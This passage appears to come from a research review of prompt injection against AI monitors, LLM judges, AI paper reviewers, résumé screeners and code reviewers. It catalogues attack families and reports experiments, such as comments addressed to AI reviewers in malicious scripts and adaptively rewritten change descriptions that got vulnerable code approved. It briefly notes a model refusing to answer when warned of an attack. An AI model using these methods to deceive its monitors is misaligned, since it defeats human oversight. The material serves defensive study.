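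An agent's explanation of its reasoning may be inaccurate even when the agent isn't trying to deceive. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which biased prompts led models to produce plausible reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. The survey concludes that audits based on such reasoning are unsound. This is true if the auditor treats the reasoning as a faithful record, but reasoning can still expose a problem. Anthropic regards judging actions and reading reasoning as complementary, because a model whose actions look harmless may reveal its intention in its reasoning. A sensible rule is for auditors to treat suspicious reasoning as evidence against an agent, but not to treat harmless-looking reasoning as evidence that the agent is safe.

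Anthropic compared several versions of its approval classifier. Adding the agent's messages and the tools' outputs to the classifier's input made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. With only the tool calls as input, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic therefore kept the user's messages and the tool calls, but removed the descriptions that the agent attaches to the calls. The drawback is that if the agent cancels a job whose name the user never mentioned, the input doesn't show whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

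Command approval and auditing are the obvious targets. Code review is harder to protect because the monitor has to review the comments and the description of the change as well as the code. An operator could have the monitor judge the code before it sees the description, and then compare the two. A mismatch between them may be a sign of injection, as may an explanation that is more about permission than about the bug.

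### Concealment from human readers

Concealment makes a person less likely to notice the attack, but it does not necessarily make the text more persuasive to the monitor. Chang and colleagues distinguish two properties. Text is hidden if the reader's normal view leaves it out, as a browser leaves out comments in a page's code. Text requires transformation if the reader can see it but must decode or translate it to understand it. Showing hidden text to a person is therefore only a partial remedy, because the person may still be unable to read it.

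The attack relies on a difference between what the model reads and what its human overseer reads. The same difference can exist between two models, since a small detector may not understand a language or encoding that the main model does. The jobs most at risk are screening email and web pages, and those in which a person confirms the monitor's decision, such as code review before a release. An auditor's findings may also go to someone who sees only a tidied transcript.

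Web pages often contain hidden text, such as labels for screen readers and descriptions for search engines, but innocent authors rarely hide instructions. The operator's software can compare the raw and displayed versions, decode what it can, and give the monitor and the person the same text. This will not catch every attack, since the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data was plain visible text, at 37.8%, ahead of text hidden in HTML attributes, at just under 20%.

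An attacker can also divide an attack among several documents, each of which looks harmless alone. Chang and colleagues warn that defences which inspect each input separately may miss such attacks. A monitor that screens one email at a time has this problem, while an auditor that reads the whole run has a better chance of detecting the attack.

### Machine-optimised text

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 37 papers on attacks, divides the attacks into those that use rules of thumb to write the injected text and those that use software to search for it. The software tries many variations and keeps those that move the model's output in the direction the attacker wants. The result may be gibberish to a human reader because the software selects text for its effect on the model rather than its meaning.

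Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, ran such searches against two small models that chose the better of two answers. One search looked for added text that maximised P(B) − P(A), where P(A) is the probability that the judge chooses the answer it originally preferred and P(B) the probability that it chooses the attacker's. The other also rewarded favourable words in the judge's written justification, so an operator who checks a verdict by reading the justification cannot assume that the attack left the justification unchanged. Random text of the same length changed only 1.2% to 1.5% of verdicts, and successful strings with their tokens shuffled changed about 3%. The judges are thus vulnerable to particular sequences of tokens rather than to strange text in general.

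The threat is greatest where an attacker can make many attempts or practise on a copy of the monitor. Code review for a public project is one such case, especially if the monitor runs on a model anyone can download. The defender may see strings of words whose improbability filters can measure, or a series of nearly identical submissions. Software can also search for fluent text, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker did with emails, in which case the repeated attempts may be the only trace.

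Useful countermeasures include limiting repeated attempts and withholding the monitor's exact scores. But operators sometimes have good reasons to give feedback. Claude Code tells the agent why the classifier denied an action so that it can find a safer method, though the explanation would also help an agent looking for a way around the denial. Anthropic limits the risk by stopping the agent after three consecutive denials or 20 in total.

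### Dilution by volume

An attacker may surround the harmful item with so much other material that the monitor gives the item too little weight. Damianakis and Psounis use the category "overload" for instructions buried in noise, but with a monitor the buried item need not be an instruction. In the running example, the one line that sends out users' passwords might be part of a change that also replaces thousands of lines of time-zone data.

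This family supposedly works because models use long inputs unevenly. The operator's software may add a second weakness if it cuts long inputs to fit. The evidence for this family is thinner than for the others. Anthropic thinks its classifier did better on shorter transcripts partly because they are easier to read, but those transcripts also lacked the agent's explanations, so the comparison does not isolate length. Maloyan and Namiot describe a winning contest entry that began with a flood of rare words, apparently to overwhelm the judges, but in their own tests this method did worse than a plain order on all five models. Neither result shows how a monitor's error rate varies with the size of the change it reviews, which is what an operator would most like to know.

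Auditing and code review are the natural targets because their inputs can be very long. A sign of this attack is a change far larger than the task required. An operator can set a size limit, block anything the monitor could not read in full, and have trusted software regenerate bulk data instead of accepting the agent's copy. Reviewing a large change in pieces also helps, as long as a later step considers the pieces together.

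### Disruption that leaves no valid verdict

Unit 42 found text intended to make models produce nonsense or repeat a word at enormous length, and text intended to trigger their safety filters so that they refuse to process a page. Any of these could prevent a monitor from returning a valid verdict. The attacks rely on the monitor being able to write something other than a verdict, and those that cause refusals also rely on its safety training.

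If the surrounding software fails closed, the attacker can't get an action approved but can still stop the work. Anthropic's limit on denials has a similar side effect. When Claude Code reaches the limit, it normally turns to the user, but without a user interface it ends the process. An outsider who could steer the agent into a few forbidden actions could therefore halt an unattended job, though this is usually much less harmful than letting the actions go ahead.

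Disruption affects command approval and screening most, because other work is waiting for their answers, whereas an audit can usually be run again. It is also easy to notice, because it produces timeouts, refusals and malformed answers that an operator can count and trace to their source. The countermeasures are to restrict the monitor's output to the permitted verdicts, cap its length and fail closed.

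### Monitors that can open links or run code

Some monitors can follow the links in a submitted change or run its tests. This gives them better evidence, since a monitor that runs the tests doesn't have to rely on the agent's claim that they pass. But these monitors also read more untrusted text, and an attacker who misleads them can misuse these abilities as well as change the verdict.

OpenAI analyses prompt injection in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. A monitor without tools has only one sink, its verdict. A monitor that opens links can also send information out, because the address it requests may contain something it has read.

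A monitor that follows links may also encounter an attack that was not in the submitted change. Chang and colleagues describe attacks in which one page directs an agent to another page that supplies the rest of the attack. The linked page may also change between the review and the agent's next visit. Running code adds a risk that doesn't depend on deceiving the model, because the code does what its author wrote with whatever access the monitor has.

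Memory creates a similar problem. A monitor that keeps notes between reviews might store an attacker's rule and later mistake it for its own guidance. Chang and colleagues discuss this kind of attack on the memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant.

It is safest to have ordinary software fetch the page or run the tests in a disposable environment, without secrets or network access beyond what the task needs, and pass the results to a monitor that has no tools. If the monitor must have tools, the operator can check what leaves the system. For example, OpenAI's Safe Url feature detects when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and blocks the transmission or asks the user to confirm it. Attacks through the monitor's tools leave traces in ordinary security logs, such as unexpected network requests.

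### Comparison of the families

| Family | Weakness | Jobs most exposed | Trace | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement commands | Weak separation of instructions and data | All, especially screening | Text addressed to an AI reviewer | Training, detectors, treating the order as evidence |
| False claims of authority, urgency or approval | No means of checking the claim | Command approval, code review | No matching entry in the records | Looking up approvals outside the reviewed text |
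| Imitated system messages, tests or verdicts | Trust in format and style | Auditing, code review | Labels or verdicts in the wrong place | Removing imitation labels, marking origins, separate logs |
| The agent's own justification | Judging the explanation instead of the action | Command approval, auditing | Mismatch between explanation and action | Withholding the agent's prose |
| Concealment | Person and model read different versions | Screening, code review with human sign-off | Difference between raw and displayed text | Decoding, and one shared version for both |
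| Machine-optimised text | Sensitivity to particular token sequences | Any job that allows repeated attempts | Improbable strings, near-identical submissions | Limits on attempts, withheld scores, improbability filters |
| Dilution by volume | Uneven use of long inputs, cut-off text | Auditing, code review | Size out of proportion to the task | Size limits, review in parts |
| Disruption | Freedom to write something other than a verdict | Command approval, screening | Timeouts, refusals, malformed answers | Restricted output, failing closed |
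| Misuse of the monitor's tools | Capabilities beyond the verdict | Any job done with tools | Unexpected network requests or file access | Disposable environments, evidence gathered by ordinary software |

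## Experiments on models that grade and compare text

Much of the controlled work on how often such attacks change a verdict has tested LLM judges rather than monitors. An LLM judge is a language model that grades, compares or accepts text, for example by scoring an essay, choosing the better of two answers or shortlisting a job applicant. *ResumeShield* (2026) points out that in hiring, the person under evaluation supplies the evaluator's input, much as a reviewed agent does for its monitor. Judges are also easy to study, because a researcher can have a judge assess the same text with and without an attack.

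Two results from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Shi and colleagues built JudgeDeceiver, which optimised injected text until a judge model chose the attacker's answer. Zheng and colleagues showed that a "null model", which gives the same response to every question, could achieve high win rates on automatic benchmarks.

### Attacks on the verdict and on the reasons for it

Maloyan and colleagues tested their machine-optimised text on two very small judge models, Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B, using paired answers from the public MT-Bench set. The attacker could run the optimising software on the judge itself.

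Text optimised to change the verdict succeeded in 31.2% of attempts on one judge and 32.4% on the other. Text optimised to improve the judge's written justification as well succeeded in 15.2% and 16.7%, perhaps because it was optimised for several aims at once. JudgeDeceiver succeeded in 22.8% and 24.1% of attempts, and handwritten appeals in only about 5%. Maloyan and colleagues do not report the number of comparisons, and they did not test whether the attacks still work when the two answers are swapped.

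Maloyan and Namiot tested five judges, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on four tasks. They drew 50 items from each task, giving 200 attempts per judge for each kind of attack, and used each judge's assessment without an attack as the baseline. Software that revised its text in response to the judge's answers succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, the most vulnerable judge, 45.7% against GPT-4 and 42.9% against Claude 3 Opus.

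Maloyan and Namiot found that a plain order to give a high score succeeded in 60.1% of attempts on Llama-3.2-3B, about twelve times the rate that Maloyan and colleagues found for handwritten appeals on judges of the same size. Part of the difference may arise because Maloyan and Namiot count an attack as successful if it moves the score by two points or changes the verdict, and many of their successes only moved the score. On Gemma-3-4B, the attack behind the 73.8% figure changed the verdict in at most 35.6% of cases. But the definition of success can't explain the whole difference, because they report that plain orders changed Llama's verdict 43.2% of the time. The models, questions and injected text also differed. An operator therefore cannot apply a success rate from one of these papers to another judge, let alone to a monitor.

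### When a higher score counts as a success

The broadest of these studies, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), tried 15 attacks on judges ranging from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-5. For each of eight tasks, such as translation and mathematics, it paired a good reference answer with a deliberately bad one and let the attacker change only the bad one. Some attacks used fixed text, while others used feedback from the judge or from a substitute model.

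On average, seven of these attacks succeeded against GPT-5 82.8% of the time. That sounds alarming, but it depends on an unusual definition. Let *s* and *s′* be the judge's scores out of ten before and after the attack, and let *e* and *e′* be a separate measure of the answer's quality, from 0 to 1. For translations, this measure is similarity to the reference answer. The adjusted shift is

d = 0.1(s′ − s) − (e′ − e),

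and the attack succeeds whenever *d* is greater than zero. Li and colleagues subtract the second term so that a real improvement in the answer does not count as manipulation.

The subtraction also has an effect in the other direction. Suppose the judge gives a bad translation 3 out of 10 both before and after the attack, but the injected text makes the translation less similar to the reference and lowers its measured quality from 0.40 to 0.35. Then *d* is 0.05, and the attack counts as a success although the judge's score did not change. A good judge would have lowered its score, but failing to penalise injected text is a much milder fault than obeying it.

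The average size of the shift is more informative. For GPT-5 it was 0.118, or about 1.2 points out of ten. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, it was 0.256, with a success rate of 92.1%. These figures don't show how many items would cross a particular threshold, which the operator of a monitor that returns scores would need to know.

### Scores, choices and committees

Li and colleagues also compared scoring with pairwise choice, in which the judge picks the better of two answers. On translation, their strongest attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against judges that scored answers and 51.1% of the time against judges that chose between two. They conclude that pairwise choice gives partial protection, and Maloyan and Namiot also recommend it.

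This is plausible, but the two percentages measure different things. In pairwise choice, an attack succeeds only if the judge does not prefer the good answer, which is a much stricter test than a small rise in score. The pairwise rate also includes any mistakes the judge would have made without an attack, and a judge that chose at random would have a rate of 50%. Li and colleagues provide more persuasive evidence from a small test in which they gave one judge more candidates. The attacked answer won less often against two rivals than against one, and larger sets generally reduced its chances further.

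The wording of the judge's instructions may matter as much as the format of its answer. Under one attack, Mistral-7B failed to choose the good translation in 37.5% of trials with one standard set of instructions and 96.3% with another. Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate ranged from 6.7% to 73.3%. Li and colleagues reduced Mistral's failure rate under that attack to 14.2% by adjusting the instructions one component at a time, but a different attack still succeeded 38.3% of the time. A vendor's test of a monitor is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will perform with a customer's own instructions.

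Committees produced the largest improvement in Maloyan and Namiot's study. The study's most effective attack succeeded 26.8% of the time against committees of five different models and 19.3% against committees of seven. Committees that mixed model architectures did significantly better than committees with a single architecture.

Voting alone cannot explain this improvement. The attack succeeded about 59% of the time, averaged over the five individual judges. If it misled each of seven judges independently at that rate, it would mislead at least four of them 68% of the time, so a simple majority vote would do worse than a single judge. Maloyan and Namiot required 60% agreement (five votes out of seven), but even then the attack should have succeeded 39% of the time, twice the rate they report. The committee members must therefore have resisted the attack better than the five individual judges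 did. Perhaps the attacker had tuned the text to one member, and the others were less susceptible to it. This is hard to check because Maloyan and Namiot describe only five models and do not explain how they made up committees of seven.

Operators of monitors can instead let any one member block an action. An attacker must then mislead every member, but false alarms become more common.

### AI reviewers of scientific papers

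Peer review is closer to code review than choosing between two short answers is, because the reviewer has to search a long document for faults. Researchers began studying it after reports of hidden instructions in real manuscripts. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three models give scores out of ten to 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The attacker added tiny white text to the end of each PDF. One version of the attack used fixed text, for which Zhou and colleagues copied four examples from real manuscripts. In the other, a model read the resulting review and revised the text, for up to three rounds.

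| Reviewer | Average score without an attack | Most effective fixed text | Revised text, highest score of up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.06 | 9.86 | 10.00 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 6.99 |

Human reviewers gave the same papers an average score of 5.12. Without an attack, GPT-5's scores were the closest to theirs, and it was also the hardest model to influence. Its rise of 1.24 points under attack still matters, because 5 on this scale means just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 means just above it.

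The table's last column probably overstates the benefit of revising the text. Zhou and colleagues kept the highest score from any round, and when a reviewer's scores vary, the highest of several tends to exceed a single score even if the text gets no better. A fairer comparison would have used the highest score from several reviews of the original text.

GPT-5 resisted texts containing blunt orders much better than texts without them. Two of the four fixed texts contained an order to disregard earlier instructions, and these barely moved its average, to 5.78 and 5.93. The other two recommended acceptance or outlined a favourable review, and raised the average to 6.55 and 6.97. Gemini did not show this pattern, since the text that influenced it most contained a blunt order. Four texts provide only weak evidence, but the GPT-5 results are consistent with the suspicion that developers have made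 more progress against obvious commands than against suggestions.

Zhou and colleagues print some of GPT-5's reasoning. For one paper, which had averaged 5 without an attack, GPT-5 treated the hidden recommendation as something the user wanted and gave the paper an 8. This looks like the confusion Ye and colleagues measured about who wrote a passage. For another paper with the same average, GPT-5 noticed the hidden order, decided to ignore it and gave a 5. That is the right response for a peer reviewer whose only task is to assess the science, but a monitor that did the same would be overlooking evidence of an attack.

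An attacker can also tune text against one model and use it on another. Text tuned against GPT-5 raised Gemini's average score from 7.03 to 9.12 and DeepSeek's from 7.06 to 9.78, but text tuned against DeepSeek raised GPT-5's only from 5.73 to 5.88. Keeping a monitor's model secret may therefore give less protection than an operator would hope, particularly if attackers can use a stronger model.

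As a countermeasure, Zhou and colleagues told DeepSeek to look for injected instructions before scoring. It found them in 99 of the 100 papers, and the average score under attack fell from 10.00 to 7.27. Even so, 25 papers scored more than 1.5 points above their scores without the attack, and 17 scored more than 1.5 points below. When the injected text was written to escape notice, DeepSeek detected it in 24 of 100 papers. Zhou and colleagues report no false-positive rate, so it isn't clear how many papers without injected instructions would have been flagged.

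*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) reports that authors can game AI peer review without injected text, by revising only a paper's presentation. A detector of hidden instructions would not catch this. The equivalent attack on a monitor would be an agent describing a bad change unusually well.

### Résumés and exam papers

In 2025 the job site Indeed was considering language models for matching applicants to jobs. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy tested how easily a résumé could mislead such a system. The model labelled each of an employer's criteria from 0 (no evidence in the résumé) to 4, and the attacker could edit only the résumé. The 1,200 tests covered every combination of ten injected texts, five OpenAI models and 24 ways of arranging and wording the prompt. Each test compared the labels with and without the injected text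 for 485 criteria across 50 pairs of applicants and jobs.

Attacks succeeded in 52.1% of the tests on gpt-4.1-mini, 48.7% on gpt-4.1-nano, 20.8% on o3-mini, 9.6% on gpt-4.1 and 0.8% on o4-mini. An attack succeeded if it produced a statistically significant drop in the number of 0 labels across the whole test, so these percentages are not shares of résumés. If about a third of the 485 labels were originally 0, as in Indeed's wider data, an attack could remove 20 of them and still count as a failure. The 0.8% for o4-mini therefore means that two of 240 set-ups had a clearly measurable weakness, and some applicants could still have gained from an attack in the other 238.

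The most successful text claimed that the chief executive had already chosen the candidate. It worked in 46.7% of tests, compared with 8% to 31% for the appeals to pity. This seems to conflict with *AgentPhishing*, where appeals to authority made detection slightly easier. However, the résumé text also contained a direct order, so it is unclear how much of its success came from the claim.

The success of attacks depended heavily on how the prompt was arranged. Attacks succeeded in up to 54% of tests when the prompt contained no warning about injected text and did not mark the résumé as untrusted. They succeeded in 4% when the résumé was marked as untrusted and placed between two statements that the candidate was attempting manipulation. Four of the five models, each with its best arrangement, resisted all ten texts. But Akdemir and Levy had not yet measured how these warnings affect the labels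 of honest applicants, and o4-mini sometimes refused to answer when told that it was reading an attack.

Li and colleagues found almost the opposite. In their experiments, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time with warnings and markers, roughly as often as without them. They used different models and tasks, which may be enough to explain the disagreement. Their definition of success may also contribute, because an attack whose injected text makes the answer worse can still count as a success even if a warning stops the judge from raising the score.

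Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, put an instruction to give a particular answer in PDF exam files containing one or two very easy sums. They were interested in automated marking, but they had six models answer the questions rather than grade answers. In the files with one question, GPT-4o always gave the attacker's answer, whether the instruction was in black or white text, and even when that answer was not among the choices. DeepSeek-V3 mostly followed the black text and ignored the white. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally resisted white text, and o3 also resisted most of the black text.

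These results come from too few questions to give reliable rates. Gemini-2.5 Flash got one of the sums wrong even without an attack, so not every wrong answer under attack can be attributed to the attack. The difference between white and black text still matters to operators, because it may come from the software that converts PDFs to text rather than from the models. If so, replacing that software could change a monitor's exposure.

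### Few tests on current models

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest judge in any of these experiments, and there are few replications on 2026 models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats Maloyan and Namiot's committee results with wider margins of error but does not test them independently. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) relies on the same experiment to compare open and proprietary judges.

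Among newer work, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) varies the position, repetition and wording of text injected into papers that Gemini-3-Flash reviews. *Style Over Substance* (2026) is closer to monitoring because it concerns judges of safety, and it reports that wrapping the same content differently can reverse their verdicts. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés. But nobody seems to have repeated the main comparisons of scoring, choice and committees on current models, so the older success rates are poor estimates of how often a current judge would fail. They are also no evidence that current judges are safe.

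### What carries over to monitors

The basic weakness found in judges carries over to monitors. Judges of several sizes, from several developers, changed their assessments because of text that had no bearing on quality, and a monitor built on the same kind of model processes its input in the same way. The rates at which judges did so are a much less reliable guide to monitors, because the two differ in their task, the incentives of the people who write the text, the strength of the model and what an attacker can learn about it.

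Monitors' task probably makes them harder to attack than graders, at least when the question has a definite answer. Li and colleagues' attacks worked best where quality is partly a matter of taste. Pairwise success averaged 62% to 74% for summarising text or code and for generating code, against 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Maloyan and Namiot's most effective attack likewise succeeded in 51.8% of attempts on code review and 68.7% on predicting human preferences. Whether a command deletes a database is closer to a question of fact, but a monitor may also have to judge whether the user would have wanted it deleted, and Anthropic's classifier already makes most of its mistakes on such questions.

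A monitor can also block anything that contains a note addressed to it, whereas a judge of translations must still give a score. Experiments that measure only whether the judge obeyed the note do not show how well such blocking would work.

Every applicant wants a good rating and every author wants a paper accepted, whereas most coding agents have no stake in the monitor's verdict beyond finishing the task. But an attacker who targets a monitor may gain access to a company's systems, which would justify far more effort than copying a sentence into a résumé. These studies also include no equivalent of a reviewed agent that writes persuasive explanations without an outsider's help, because the judges' attackers all chose their text for its effect on the verdict.

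Many of the highest attack success rates come from tests on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the evidence that stronger models resist better is mixed. In Indeed's tests, gpt-4.1 resisted far better than its smaller versions, and o4-mini did better still. Li and colleagues found no consistent advantage for reasoning models, although their definition of success makes that result hard to interpret. Operators also have a financial incentive to use small models, since an approval monitor may have to read every command an agent proposes. The results for small judges may therefore be more relevant to monitoring than they first appear.

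Attackers in these experiments also had access that a monitored agent may lack. The attack on the verdict in Maloyan and colleagues' study required a copy of the judge, and the iterative attack on paper reviewers required the score and text of each review. A monitor's operator can withhold both kinds of access, though a coding agent that receives a reason for each denial still gets more feedback than a job applicant who submits one résumé and receives no reply.

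## Experiments on AI security reviewers

A security reviewer reads code, logs or web pages and decides whether they are dangerous. This is closer to monitoring than grading is, since the author of the text may be hostile and other software may act on the verdict. The published experiments seem to contradict each other, because misleading text hid attacks in some and helped expose them in others. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers ran their tests and what they counted.

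### Notices to AI reviewers in Cloudflare scripts

In March 2026 Cloudforce One, the threat research team at the internet company Cloudflare, noticed a surge of scripts that people were using to run VPNs and proxies on the company's servers. One script contained thousands of lines of repetitive comments, which are notes that the computer ignores when it runs a program. The comments, written in several languages, told AI code reviewers that the file was legitimate. They show that the script's author expected an AI reviewer, but they don't show that the tactic worked. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes this discovery and the experiments that followed.

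The team's first trial used 2,700 model calls on snippets of about 2,000 tokens. For most of the cheaper models, heavy use of false assurances made detection more likely. The team then ran a larger experiment because a real reviewer usually receives the whole script, and an attacker may scatter comments through it.

One experiment used 100 scripts that Cloudflare had confirmed as malicious or abusive. Fifty-two were for phishing, 35 were proxies or tunnels, and the rest abused file hosting or streaming. Software inserted between 1 and 1,000 misleading comments at random points between statements, in five languages, which gave 23 versions of each script. Seven unnamed models, three of them "frontier" and four cheaper, labelled the versions malicious or benign. The experiment took 18,400 calls.

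Average detection was 67.3% on the unmodified scripts. Detection fell to 53.3% when the comments made up less than 1% of the file, but rose to 77.0% when they made up between 1% and 10%, and to about 99% above 25%. Cloudflare concludes that a few subtle assurances can nudge a model towards a "benign" verdict, but that models treat a great many as a sign of fraud.

### Why an obvious notice can raise suspicion

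Hundreds of comments telling an AI reviewer that a file is harmless are probably a clue that something is wrong, because an honest programmer has little reason to write them. The comments also leave the harmful code unchanged, so the reviewer has all the evidence it would have had without them.

The results for individual models support this. With 1,000 comments in each script, detection rose for five of the seven models, and one of the cheaper models went from 65% to 91%. But the model with the best detection on unmodified scripts, at 90%, fell to 67% with 20 comments and recovered only to 72% with 1,000. An operator who chose a reviewer by its results without an attack would have chosen the model that these comments misled most.

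Suspicion can also lead a model to flag harmless code, but the experiment could not measure how often, because every script in it was malicious or abusive. One model detected 68% of scripts with 1,000 English comments and 82% of scripts with the same number in Russian. It treated the Russian comments as a sign of social engineering, and might be equally suspicious of an honest programmer who writes in Russian.

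### Why file size mattered more than wording

The apparent success of sparse comments is harder to interpret because it may partly reflect file size. Twenty comments are a tiny fraction of a 4 MB file but may be a large fraction of a short script. Large files are therefore overrepresented in the group with less than 1% comments, and the models missed most of the largest files even without comments. Cloudflare's breakdown by size can be used to check how much of the effect comes from file size.

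| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detection with no comments | With one comment | With 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Weighting each row by its number of scripts gives an average detection rate of 66.8% with no comments, 65.1% with one and 66.9% with 20. So adding a few comments to the same 100 scripts made almost no difference on average. Most of the 14-point fall is probably due to which files ended up in the group with few comments, not to how persuasive the comments were. File selection also affects the 99% figure, but in the opposite direction, because comments can easily fill a quarter of a small file and the models already caught nearly all the small files.

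The difference between small and large files is much bigger. Detection was 94% or more for scripts under 500 KB and between 12% and 18% for those over 3 MB, whether or not they contained misleading comments. Cloudflare suggests that a large file may not fit in the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once), and that even if it fits, thousands of lines of harmless library code may distract the model from a few harmful ones.

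These explanations call for different remedies, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The largest context window tested held about 2.8 MB, so no model read any file over 3 MB in full. Cloudflare reports that models with the largest window missed code that sent stolen data through Telegram, which suggests that distraction also plays a part. But its researchers didn't test the same malicious code in files of different sizes, so the large scripts may also have been harder to judge for other reasons.

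One result fits neither explanation well: the model that detected 90% of the unmodified scripts also had the smallest context window, about 376 KB. It missed about ten scripts, so it must have caught at least about 23 of the 33 largest while reading only a small part of each. It may have recognised something near the beginning of these scripts, or it may have been quick to label scripts malicious. Tests on harmless scripts would help to distinguish these possibilities.

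Even so, these are the most direct figures available on how detection varies with the amount of material the monitor reviews. They strengthen the case for blocking anything it could not read in full.

### Malformed answers

At 1,000 comments, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. This differs from calling a malicious script benign because the model makes no judgement. A garbled answer still lets the script through unless the surrounding software blocks any script that lacks a valid verdict.

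A detection rate can hide malformed answers. Suppose a model reviews 100 malicious scripts, labels 76 of them malicious and 4 benign, and gives malformed answers for the other 20. If the researchers leave those 20 out, the model's detection rate is 76 out of 80, or 95%. But software that blocks only scripts labeled malicious would let 24 of the 100 through.

Cloudflare left malformed answers out of its comparison of comment ratios. It recorded their rates but did not publish them, so the 99% figure may overstate how many scripts a working system would have blocked. Operators testing a monitor should count wrong and missing verdicts separately, because failing closed helps only with the missing ones.

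### Limits of the Cloudflare study

Software inserted the comments at random, so an attacker who chose the wording and position for a particular script might do better. Cloudflare acknowledges that its inserted text may be less subtle than a real attacker's. It also shortened 47 of the scripts to fit the models' limits. Because it doesn't name the models, nobody else can repeat the test on them or tell whether a given product uses one.

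A smaller issue is that Cloudflare reports 18,400 calls, but seven models and 23 versions of 100 scripts would need only 16,100. Cloudflare does not explain the extra 2,300 calls, exactly the number one more model would need. None of this undermines the contrast between small and large files, but it is a reason not to rely on differences of a few points.

### Misleading comments in code review

The comments in that experiment made general claims about whole scripts, whereas *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested false claims about particular flaws. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability, and gave eight models the same code with different comments. Some comments claimed that a security team had already approved the code, or that another system dealt with the danger.

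The misleading comments had little effect. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 95% of the vulnerabilities without comments and 94% with the misleading ones, and GPT-5.2's detection rate fell from 93% to 92%. None of the eight models' rates changed by more than about five percentage points in either direction, and no change was statistically significant. More elaborate comments, with invented review records or references to real security standards, were no more effective on the 30 programs where Thornton tried them.

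Thornton suggests that models have seen many programs whose comments disagree with the code, and that they can check a comment against the code beside it. This fits the finding that LLM judges were harder to influence on questions with a definite answer. But the programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, so the relevant code was always in view. A test on 100 programs can also miss a modest effect. By Thornton's calculation, five new misses with no new detections would not have reached the usual threshold for significance. The comments were also fixed in advance, so this was a static test.

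Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, ran both static and adaptive tests on real projects. They wrote changes that undid the fixes for 33 known vulnerabilities in 20 projects and submitted them to isolated copies of those projects. The reviewers were Claude Code and CodeRabbit, a specialised review product. When the changes had bland descriptions, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33.

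The static test added fixed claims of authority or correctness, or a false statement of the change's purpose. In 264 trials, these turned only one rejection into an approval, and that approval did not recur in any of five reruns. Some claims backfired. Claude Code approved one change with a bland description but rejected it when its description said it added a protection that the code removed. In another case, Claude Code remarked that real security engineers would not need to state their credentials in code comments.

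In the adaptive test, another model used the reviewer's feedback to rewrite the description after each rejection, for up to 11 reviews. The reviewers approved 32 of the 33 changes. Four of the 33 had already passed with a bland description, so persuasion changed the outcome for 28 of the other 29. The approvals held in 76% of reruns for Claude Code and 66% for CodeRabbit, so they were not just luck.

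The same reviewers therefore looked almost immune in one test and almost defenceless in the other. This is the best reason to be cautious about Thornton's result, though that result may be correct for attackers who get only one try. Alexopoulos and colleagues also point out that an attacker can practise on a private copy of an open-source project's review system. The defender then sees only the final version of the attack, so limiting repeated submissions would not help.

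Comments do not always help the attacker, and removing them before review can reduce detection. In Thornton's tests, removing them lowered one model's detection rate from 93% to 89%.

### Claims in the reviewer's instructions

A reviewer also receives text outside the code, such as the operator's request, the author's name or the result of an earlier scan. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the same code, varying only this context. They compared reassuring context, such as a prestigious author or an earlier verdict of "safe", with alarming context, such as a junior author or an earlier verdict of "vulnerable".

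Average susceptibility was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's reputation. These figures compare a reassuring context with an alarming one, so they probably overstate what an attacker would gain by replacing a neutral context with a reassuring one. The operator also normally controls the task's wording, which had the largest effect. Still, Shahriar and colleagues report that an attack with forged context made a reviewer miss up to 97% of the vulnerabilities it had previously detected.

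Context mainly changed how willing the models were to call code vulnerable, not how well they told vulnerable code from safe code. Detections and false alarms rose and fell together. Models often changed a verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw.

In a separate experiment on prompts, Alexopoulos and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of vulnerable files with a neutral prompt, but only 3.6% when the prompt asserted that the files were free of the vulnerability in question. Even with the neutral prompt, the model barely distinguished vulnerable files from fixed ones, since it also flagged 96.8% of the files in which developers had fixed the vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell much less, from 95.7% to 88.8%, though it too flagged 88% of the fixed files under the neutral prompt. Some of the flags on fixed files, particularly Opus's,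 pointed to other genuine bugs.

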